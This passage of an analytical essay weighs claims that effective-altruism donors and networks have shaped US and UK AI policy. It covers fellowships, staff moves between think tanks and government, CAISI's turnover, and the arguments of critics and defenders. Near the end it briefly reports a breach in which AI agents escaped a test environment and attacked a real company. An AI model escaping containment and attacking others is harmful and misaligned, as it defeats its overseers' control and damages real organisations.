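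The original call for applicants only partly fits these statements. Open Philanthropy issued it under its own name and aimed it at people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. It expected to pay some fellows directly, and a fellowship could be extended only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed. POLITICO also found a document, last updated in August 2022, that invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

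Levine's statement could still be true, because Zwetsloot may have chosen and trained the fellows without the funder's help. But Open Philanthropy had decided what the programme was about and what sort of person should apply, which could produce a selection effect even if it never looked at an application. The fellowship also still reaches people through the movement, whose website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks.

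Horizon has since found other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 percent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts that let donors give to charity without being named in the recipient's filings, so the movement's real share could be well above 39 percent, but outsiders can't tell.

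### Fellows who worked on export controls

Many effective altruists support limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Washington Examiner looked for Horizon fellows who had worked on such limits and described three cases.

Horizon's own profiles of its fellows include two who worked on export controls. One did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers the controls, and studied whether they could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles are good evidence of what the fellows worked on, but they don't show that the fellows changed anything, since export controls are a normal part of the work at both places. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* also lists export controls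 among the many subjects on which its fellows advise their offices.

The third case is more suggestive. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A bill names its sponsors but not the staff who drafted it, so the text does not show how much, if anything, the fellow contributed. Banks was also already a prominent critic of China.

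Hosts who answered questions mostly described a modest role. Heinrich's spokesperson told POLITICO that his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's spokesperson said his biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises chip factories and research. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow, who came straight from OpenAI, was working on the senator's plan to license AI developers. Rounds's office did not reply.

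Senators' offices have some reason to play down a fellow's role, since voters expect senators to be responsible for their own bills. But Open Philanthropy told applicants that congressional fellows would help to draft legislation, as permanent staff do every day. Some fellows have probably written parts of AI bills, though there is much less evidence that they chose the bills' aims.

A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views on export controls and effective altruism varied widely, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon's effect on government may be larger after the fellowships end, because over 90 percent of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy or government.

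### Careers between research centres and government

Jason Matheny has probably moved between government and research organisations tied to effective altruism more visibly than anyone else. His interest in catastrophic risk predates his ties to the movement's largest funder. His 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* argued that even expensive efforts to prevent extinction could be cost-effective. He directed the research agency of the US intelligence services from 2015 to 2018 and opened CSET in January 2019. In March 2021 he joined the Biden White House to coordinate policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 he became president of RAND.

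Several colleagues took similar paths. Jeff Alstott worked with Matheny in the White House and then at RAND. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes both came from CSET. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and Horizon has placed fellows at CSET and RAND. People who know each other this well can recommend one another for jobs and hear early what officials want to know. Critics see the same connections as a sign of infiltration. But Matheny held a senior government post before Open Philanthropy paid for CSET, so the movement's money doesn't explain his whole career.

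Paul Christiano had strong technical qualifications and close ties to effective altruism. At OpenAI he helped to develop a now-standard way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In April 2024 the Commerce Department announced that he would be head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, responsible for designing tests of the most advanced models. He was an obvious candidate because his old team had done some of the first such tests.

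A month before the department appointed him, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute, were threatening to resign if he got the job. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many staff shared this fear.

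Christiano and Matheny were also among the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who help choose its board. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 when he joined the government.

Other officials have had ties to Anthropic but no obvious ties to effective altruism. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, came from a White House job in economic policy and went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Her move is reasonable to question, since the institute tested the company's models. But this is the ordinary concern about officials who join an industry they dealt with, and the move isn't evidence of a link to effective altruism.

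### Advisers to the British institute

Christiano also advised Britain, and in September 2023 he was on the external advisory board of the AI taskforce that became UK AISI. Other members included Yoshua Bengio, a senior doctor and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic. The government said he had agreed to steps to deal with his conflicts of interest.

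Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is its clearest link to a centre tied to effective altruism. She helped run GovAI when it was still part of Oxford, then worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the government. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

POLITICO wrote in its 2023 investigation that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. It gave no count to support this, and the advisory board was more varied than the phrase suggests. A safer claim is that several of the senior technical people came from centres and companies where the movement is well represented. The government had few other places to recruit from in 2023, when not many people outside the AI companies had tested an advanced model for dangerous abilities.

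### The Burns case and the changes at CAISI

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says the government fired him within days. According to NDTV, reports at the time suggested that Burns was forced out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. This explanation is plausible but secondhand.

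According to NDTV, the objection to Burns was about his former employer. Forlini wrote about the administration's attacks on effective altruism in September, five months after Burns had left, which doesn't show that officials already had the movement in mind in April. Two years earlier, the reported complaint about Christiano was about effective altruism, and the government of the day appointed him anyway. Either a former employer or a tie to effective altruism could count against researchers who are considering a job at CAISI now.

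Past employment at Anthropic can't explain all of the turnover among CAISI's directors. The next director, Chris Fall, had a conventional government background, having led the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, the Commerce Department official who oversees NIST, took over temporarily, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director.

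The White House has taken a larger part in running the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a story in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns left. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

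On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report to a White House office. The sources described an informal arrangement, so the centre legally remains part of the Commerce Department.

Some critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Until it publishes them again, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the new arrangement has changed its conclusions.

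## The case that the network tilts AI policy

Horizon's fellowships became politically controversial in October 2023, when POLITICO used them to argue that the donors who paid for them wanted Washington to concentrate on long-term, catastrophic risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing and lead to licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same donors.

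POLITICO documented the payments well, but the claim about distraction came mostly from people it interviewed. That December, the same reporter extended the argument to the White House in *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon, 2023). *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, apparently a repost of that article, describes a "small army" of believers who were "dominating" how officials and think tanks approached AI, which is a much stronger claim than that some fellows had influential jobs.

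People who accept some version of this argument disagree about what is wrong with the resulting policy. Researchers who study AI's present harms, critics of corporate power, left-wing critics of US policy on China and the Trump administration want very different things from AI policy. Some of them would probably dislike each other's policies more than the movement's.

### One community's standards of evidence

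Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors give perhaps the most careful version of the first criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a community's way of deciding what counts as knowledge. The five researchers examined the field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that the community recruits people and produces knowledge in ways that reinforce each other. For example, donors from one community might fund the forum where a student discovers AI risk, the career advice the student gets from a group that ranks it among the world's most important problems, the essay prize the student wins and the research grant that follows.

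Officials treat agreement among experts as evidence. Ten reports with the same conclusion are convincing if their writers reached it separately, but much less so if the writers all learned the subject in the same place and cite one another.

Critics also object to the kind of evidence the community accepts. Nobody has observed an AI system causing human extinction, so arguments about it rely heavily on forecasts and thought experiments. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01 percent chance means 800,000. No existing data can settle which figure is closer, but the choice greatly affects how extinction ranks against harms such as faulty software that denies people welfare benefits. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* makes the related complaint that effective altruists try to reduce very complex goals to "impartial"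 equations.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and several other ideologies, and trace them all to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these ideas motivate both the attempt to build AGI and the fear of it. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety without first specifying what it is for, so developers should build narrower systems with defined uses. This engineering argument doesn't depend on the link to eugenics, and is probably more useful to a regulator.

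Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* that the effective altruism movement emphasised global poverty in public, while its core members were concerned with AI and existential risk from early on. If she is right, an official who associates the movement with malaria nets may misunderstand the people giving advice on AI.

These researchers mostly want governments to deal with discrimination, surveillance, poor working conditions and other harms that people already suffer. Ahmed and her co-authors describe how the safety community works, but a study of this kind can't measure how much money or attention these harms would have received without that community.

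### Warnings that may suit the largest companies

Critics of corporate power argue that rules on catastrophic risk could protect the biggest companies from competition, even if the researchers who proposed them never intended it. If the danger comes from a few extremely capable models, the obvious remedies are licences, expensive tests, strict security and limits on releasing models for anyone to download. Much of the cost of complying is the same for a large company as for a small one. A bill of $5 million would be 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million. Warnings of catastrophe may also work as advertising, because they imply that a company's products are very powerful.

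The critics can also point to financial and personal links. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and according to Yáñez-Richards, donors from the movement helped finance Anthropic when it was founded. Khaleej Times reports that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These links give people close to the movement's main funder a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but they don't establish that the policies the funder pays researchers to study would help the company.

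A 2026 New Republic article argues that effective altruism, and longtermism especially, gives very rich people a moral excuse for gathering more wealth and power, because they can claim to be putting it to the best possible use. It also argues that a movement that calculates the one best use of scarce resources will tend to defer to an elite that claims to know the answer. The article accepts that this isn't true of everyone in the movement and that some members fund worthy projects. This is mainly a criticism of motives, and a rule could be good even if the donor who funded the research behind it wanted an excuse for being rich.

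Politicians on the right have made a similar point about companies. Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies might ask for regulation to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But Vance wanted fewer rules, while left-wing critics of corporate power generally want stronger ones, such as competition law, aimed at the largest companies.

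### Rivalry with China

Jacobin argues that American critics of effective altruism have focused on domestic problems, such as sexist or racist assumptions in AI, and overlooked the movement's influence on foreign policy. It considers this influence the movement's most serious danger. It says think tanks with ties to the movement presented AI as a new arms race and so encouraged the White House to treat China's technical progress as a threat. Its main example is CSET and the chip controls of October 2022.

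The argument should worry people who fear catastrophic AI risk, because many of them also fear a race. RAND's own paper on AGI and national security lists the race to build AGI among the things that could make war more likely. Restrictions that deepen mistrust could also make it harder for the two governments to agree on safety measures later. But the public evidence doesn't establish that CSET directed the controls.

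Trump's allies accuse the same network of helping China by slowing American AI development. Both accusations could be partly right, since a think tank can support export controls and domestic safety rules at the same time. The critics disagree about whether American policy towards China should be softer or tougher.

### From foreign influence to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Conservative criticism of GovAI started over foreign-agent registration, not effective altruism. In a letter dated 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether GovAI had broken the law by failing to register as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He listed its comments to federal agencies, its appearance at a Senate forum and its meetings with policymakers in Washington. He also mentioned a San Francisco conference it was hosting with UK AISI, and noted that draft NIST guidance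 cited GovAI several times.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who try to influence US policy on behalf of a foreign principal, which must direct their activities or pay for most of them. Cruz gave good evidence that GovAI was British and sought to influence American policy, but much less that it acted for anyone else. A joint conference and research collaborations don't establish that the British government controlled or financed it. He called GovAI the principal and its American branch a "shell subsidiary", but the act requires the agent to register, not the principal.

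Cruz's letter does not mention effective altruism. He connected GovAI with European regulation and censorship, and said GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. The accompanying press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), accuses Europeans of trying to "hamstring" American AI.

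A year later, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote a post blaming a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and concluded that the groups were a "top down" movement with no real grassroots.

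Sacks then claimed that this money had changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison is weak evidence because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic history. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which were not the billionaires' concerns. That reply looks weaker since September 2026, when Forlini cited a POLITICO poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then the Hugging Face attack and the AI companies' own warnings had given people reasons to worry that had little to do with donations.

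### The America First objection

The administration argues that the United States is competing with China over a technology that could decide which of them is more powerful, and that safety rules would delay American companies without slowing Chinese ones. It also argues that the people who want those rules follow a philosophy that gives foreigners and future generations as much weight as living Americans, whereas American officials have a particular duty to Americans. According to a commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, licensing and international agreements would also destroy well-paid jobs.

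Compact argues on moral rather than political grounds that obligations grow out of particular relationships, so loving one's own daughter more than a distant stranger isn't a defect to correct. Even an admiring editorial from The Economist, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, agrees that the movement's calculations downplay duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. This is a serious objection to effective altruism, but it matters less for AI policy, because Americans and their children would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe.

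Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, objects to the movement as undemocratic. Yáñez-Richards quotes him comparing AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In both, Sankar wrote, a small group claims special knowledge of humanity's future and concludes that it must restrain everyone else for their own good.

### The campaign of September 2026

The Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name in mid-September 2026, after Dario Amodei and other prominent figures called for slower AI development. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. That week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the post for satire. Pete Hegseth, the defence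 secretary, called the philosophy "defective altruism", and his under secretary Emil Michael called it "pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo attacking the movement began circulating in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). A political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House wrote the memo, though some later reports called it a White House memo. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It names Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, and describes his sister's marriage to Karnofsky as part of "the Anthropic knot".

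The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly linking any of them to Amodei. Much of its effect depends on association. Amodei knows effective altruists, some of whom hold views that most conservatives dislike, and a reader may connect him to those views without the author having to defend the connection.

According to Forlini, opponents of regulation hoped to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation. The campaign may also affect who checks AI systems. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which relays a Washington Post report of 6 October, reports that Trump's allies in the technology industry want large consulting firms to audit AI instead of nonprofits. Sacks had written that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that it would set up an external evaluation team with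 the consulting firm Accenture. METR takes no money from AI companies, so Sacks's accusation has to depend on personal links and METR's need for access to their models. A consulting firm paid by the AI companies it audits has a more obvious conflict of interest.

Some of Trump's supporters disagree with the administration and want something close to the kind of rule it blames on effective altruists. In May 2026 more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, wrote to Trump asking him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The group behind the letter, Humans First, has effective altruists in its history, and Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies suspect it of being "astroturf", a paid campaign made to look like a popular one. The group's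 origins may explain who organised the letter, but not why Bannon agreed with it.

### Two partisan investigations

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, tried to measure the network's money in *The $43 Billion Machine*. Its total combines $5.9 billion that donors have already given with $37.8 billion that they have promised, so more than 85 percent has yet to be given. Much of the promised money depends on whether Anthropic's seven co-founders keep their pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and on what their shares turn out to be worth. Pirate Wires also expects newly rich AI employees to give through a few organisations close to the movement, such as Coefficient Giving, so Bull Moose may well be right about where a lot of the money will go.

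Coefficient Giving provided $3.9 billion, about two thirds of the money already given. That figure covers all of its causes, including global health, so much of it had nothing to do with AI policy. According to the report, the network also made $611 million in political donations, 99.8 percent of which went to Democrats. Anyone can check public donations against election records, but the records don't show what the donors wanted in return. The total includes donations from people such as Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who was giving heavily to Democrats long before he joined Anthropic's board in 2025. It may also miss secret donations, since Bankman-Fried said in 2022 that he had secretly given Republicans about as much as Democrats.

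Bull Moose relies most on inference when it calls organisations "front groups" and "captive think tanks". It presents AI bills in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee as the network's attempt to copy a California law. Republicans dominate all five legislatures, so the bills would need votes from Republicans, who received almost none of the political money by Bull Moose's own count.

The Stanford Review compiled a timeline of the response to the Hugging Face attack, looking for coordination. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. In September the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. Coxon's X account was less than a week old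 and had no followers, but three accounts, including one belonging to Encode's general counsel, shared his posts within 15 minutes.

These details are fairly good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement with other people. Newspapers often hold an interview until the subject is ready to go public, and a lawyer at an advocacy group probably did not find an unknown account so quickly by chance. But the Review goes much further, claiming that effective altruists used the breach, the letter and the resignation in one "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown.

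The Review relies mostly on personal and financial ties for its larger claim. It lists old accounts on the movement's forum, former jobs, shared donors, a marriage, a former girlfriend and Amodei's time as Paul Christiano's roommate. Some of these ties are informative. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015, a link that grant records alone would not reveal. Other ties are weaker. The Review counts Jason Crawford as an effective altruist, although he is much better known for promoting the progress movement.

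### What shared ties can prove

A shared donor is weak evidence of coordination in a field with so few donors. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that two groups coordinated, and that groups that coordinate always share a donor. If 80 percent of groups that act separately also share one, finding a common donor raises the probability of coordination only to about 24 percent:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

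If only 5 percent of separate groups shared a donor, finding a shared donor would raise the probability of coordination to about 83 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a link that would be suspicious in a large industry is very weak evidence here. Private messages, a shared draft or an instruction from a funder would be much stronger evidence, because groups that act separately rarely have them. Roytburg makes the related point that the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate.

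Inferring beliefs from ties can also make an accusation impossible to answer. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* argues that many people avoid the effective altruist label because of Bankman-Fried, but that there are "many ways to tell" who subscribes to the ideology. Some people surely do avoid the label for that reason, but if every denial is dismissed, a person who isn't an effective altruist has no way to show it. The same method could also be used against the critics, since Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, whose officials attacked effective altruism in the same month as Sankar.

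### The argument in four premises

The four groups rarely set out their reasoning in full, but they share roughly this argument:

1. A few donors linked to effective altruism pay for a large part of the research and advice on catastrophic AI risk.
2. The people they pay mostly agree about which risks matter and what governments should do, because the donors chose them for their views or influenced them.
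3. Governments have adopted policies that they would not have adopted without these people.
4. Those policies are worse than what governments would otherwise have done.

If all four premises are true, the donors have tilted AI policy for the worse. None of the premises requires a secret plan, because a selection effect alone could push policy in one direction. Failing to prove coordination therefore doesn't refute the argument.

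The first three premises are factual claims. The first can be tested with grant records, as long as research funded by governments, companies and other donors is also counted. The second could be tested by comparing the recommendations of funded researchers with those of similar researchers who have other funders. The third is the hardest to test because nobody can observe what a government would have done otherwise, but drafts, dates and officials' messages can provide some evidence.

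The fourth premise mixes facts with values, and each group has its own version. Researchers on present harms need evidence that the focus on catastrophic risk took money or attention from other problems. Critics of corporate power need evidence that the rules helped large companies against small ones. The critics on the left need evidence that the think tanks made relations with China worse, and the administration needs evidence that safety rules slowed American developers more than Chinese ones. Even with good evidence, the groups would disagree about what counts as harm. If a rule delayed a powerful new model by six months, the administration would consider that a serious harm, but Gebru might welcome it.

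## The case that this is ordinary and useful policy research

Few defenders of the network answer its critics premise by premise, but their interviews, essays and announcements contain replies to all four premises. They concede most of the first and dispute the fourth most strongly.

### Who else would have paid

The first premise, that a few donors pay for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, is hard to dispute. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025, against roughly $60 million from Longview and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving's grants make up a little over 70 percent of all the giving the bulletin counts for that year. The bulletin's 2026 estimates would lower that share to about 56 percent, mostly because they include much more from Longview and $250 million from the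 OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. These figures are rough, include some double counting and cover AI safety as a whole, so the share for policy advice alone could be quite different.

Defenders reply that governments needed technical advice and nobody else would pay for it. Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, made a version of this argument in July 2026, when he joined Coefficient Giving to oversee its work on US AI policy. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he writes that handling AI well will take capable institutions, "many of which don't exist yet", and that philanthropy has a critical role in building them.

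"Nobody else" is an exaggeration. The Pentagon had its own people working on AI risk, and TechCongress was placing technologists in Congress before Horizon existed. Other philanthropies now pay for AI policy work too, mostly on AI's present effects. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $3 million for a project that includes library discussions about how AI should be used. The defenders' claim is closer to the truth for research on losing control of advanced AI, which few philanthropists supported in 2015.

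AI companies also pay for policy research. In August 2026, OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects at outside organisations. The recipients include the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* says the company wants the recipients to test, challenge and build on proposals it published in April. So OpenAI at least partly chose the questions, and it has a commercial interest in the answers. Without Coefficient Giving, companies like OpenAI might have paid for more of the research on how to regulate them.

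### How open the funding is

Defenders also point out that all policy research has funders. RAND gets most of its income from US federal agencies, which are the main audience for its advice. Coefficient Giving can add that it publishes its grants and their amounts, whereas RAND lists its funders without amounts.

The published lists contain "the vast majority" of grants but not all, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The funder leaves some out if publicity could endanger a grantee or make its work much less effective, "especially if they're operating in sensitive political or legal environments". Most entries appear within a few months, and some combine several grants. The funder also stopped writing a summary page for most grants in mid-2025, just before its AI giving grew quickly.

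The published entries are therefore good evidence of the grants they list, but only weak evidence that there were no others. The exception for sensitive politics is reasonable, but it probably applies to grants for AI policy more often than to grants for malaria nets.

Campaign money is harder to follow. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, doesn't have to name its donors because it is a 501(c)(4). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that the group passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on election advertising but normally have to disclose their donors. The only donor the group had disclosed was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it was used to influence federal elections.

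This weakens any broader claim that the AI safety movement is open about its money, though it doesn't contradict what Coefficient Giving says about its own grants. Build American AI, an advocacy group on the industry's side, hides its donors in the same way, but at the time it was not passing money to super PACs. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the article is also a small example of a grantee criticising a group on its own side of the debate.

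### Think tanks of many political colours

The second premise is that the people these donors pay mostly agree, because the donors chose them for their views or influenced them. Defenders answer that one of these donors, Coefficient Giving, supports organisations with very different politics. It has funded the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both near the political centre, as well as the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Roosevelt Institute. In 2025 it gave more than $1 million to CNAS, the defence think tank. Watney once worked at the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, which both favour free markets.

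These grants do cover a range, but unevenly. Some were probably for economic policy and had nothing to do with AI. Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money, told Coefficient Giving's staff that it wasn't the right donor for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. The staff took those proposals to other donors, and said they lacked promising conservative projects rather than money to fund them. In 2025 Good Ventures agreed to consider more such work, case by case.

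Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* lists the funder's past grants for criminal justice reform, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice between 2016 and 2018. A spokesperson said the funder stopped making such grants in 2021. The grants had nothing to do with AI, but they help explain why a Republican might doubt the funder's neutrality.

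Party politics is a poor measure of disagreement about AI, because two think tanks can disagree about taxes and immigration and still both want the government to test advanced models. Grants to people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would be better evidence against the second premise. Coefficient Giving's staff say they have funded hundreds of people who reject basic assumptions behind its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubt that AI poses such a risk. Outsiders would need a list of names to check this.

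Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that neither effective altruism nor effective accelerationism, a rival movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, was "particularly helpful". He added, "I invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda", because RAND "is not set up to do that". He was speaking for himself rather than for RAND. He also risked little by saying this, because Open Philanthropy supplied only a small part of RAND's revenue. The same remark would be better evidence from someone at CAST, RAND's centre for AI and security, because donors pay for much of CAST's research.

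Horizon and GovAI rely more on rules, such as Horizon's limits on which donors it accepts and GovAI's conflict-of-interest policy. These rules can stop a donor or an interested colleague from interfering, but they do very little about a selection effect.

### Did outsiders reach the same view independently?

The third premise is that governments adopted policies they would not have adopted without these people. Defenders have two replies, which don't fit together very well. One is that governments would have worried about advanced AI anyway, because many scientists outside the movement do. The other is that the movement's work made a valuable difference. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruism conference in New York, said in the Agence France-Presse report published by Khaleej Times that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously even today.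 If he is right, the third premise is broadly true, and defenders have to show that the resulting policies were good.

The worry is older than the movement. Singer, in his reply to the Trump administration, points out that Alan Turing warned in the 1950s about machines displacing humans. But people can still come to the worry through the movement's network. Elon Musk spent years warning about AI and, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, helped to create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against it. He had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that a book co-written by the rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky convinced Representative Greg Casar (*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). Neither case is good evidence that outsiders reached the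 same conclusion independently.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are much better evidence. They helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and they were famous long before donors linked to effective altruism could have affected their careers. Bengio's nonprofit later took money from some of those donors, but he had started warning about catastrophic risk about two years before he launched it. Both men had surely come across the movement's arguments, so their agreement should count roughly as a mathematician's check of someone else's proof would. Such a check is valuable even though the mathematician didn't discover the proof independently, but an argument about future AI is much harder to check than a proof.

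Other people with technical knowledge disagree. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat in 2024 that he didn't think large language models posed an existential threat. He also has commercial interests, since Cohere competes with Anthropic. The concern is therefore respectable among experts outside the movement, but their opinions don't establish that it is right.

### Whether the policies are worse

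The fourth premise is that the policies are worse than what governments would otherwise have done. Cari Tuna, whose money pays for much of the research, told Forbes India that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that careful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. By the same reasoning, AI safety rules could help the industry in the long run. This argument only works if the early rules would prevent accidents, and it doesn't show which rules would.

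Defenders can now also point to real incidents. When Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, he said the danger was "no longer theoretical". The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* quotes him while accusing effective altruists of exploiting the breach. Redwood, which helped investigate it, runs on a large grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports. But Lieu was responding to the companies' own disclosures, weeks before Redwood and METR published their findings.

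The breach makes one part of the concern much less speculative, since AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked a real company. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, and it doesn't show that compute thresholds or licences would have prevented the attack. Someone who cares only about ordinary cybersecurity could be just as alarmed by it.

Singer's position is close to this. He writes that he has never been an AI doomer and has often objected to what he sees as the movement's excessive attention to extinction. But he thinks that controlling AI to avoid extremely serious harm, even harm that humanity would survive, is no longer a long-term issue. That partly answers critics who think the case for AI rules depends on longtermism. He also cites an Ipsos poll from March, four months before the breach became public, in which 66 percent of American adults agreed that AI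 development should slow down. The poll can't show whether they were worried about catastrophe, their jobs or something else.

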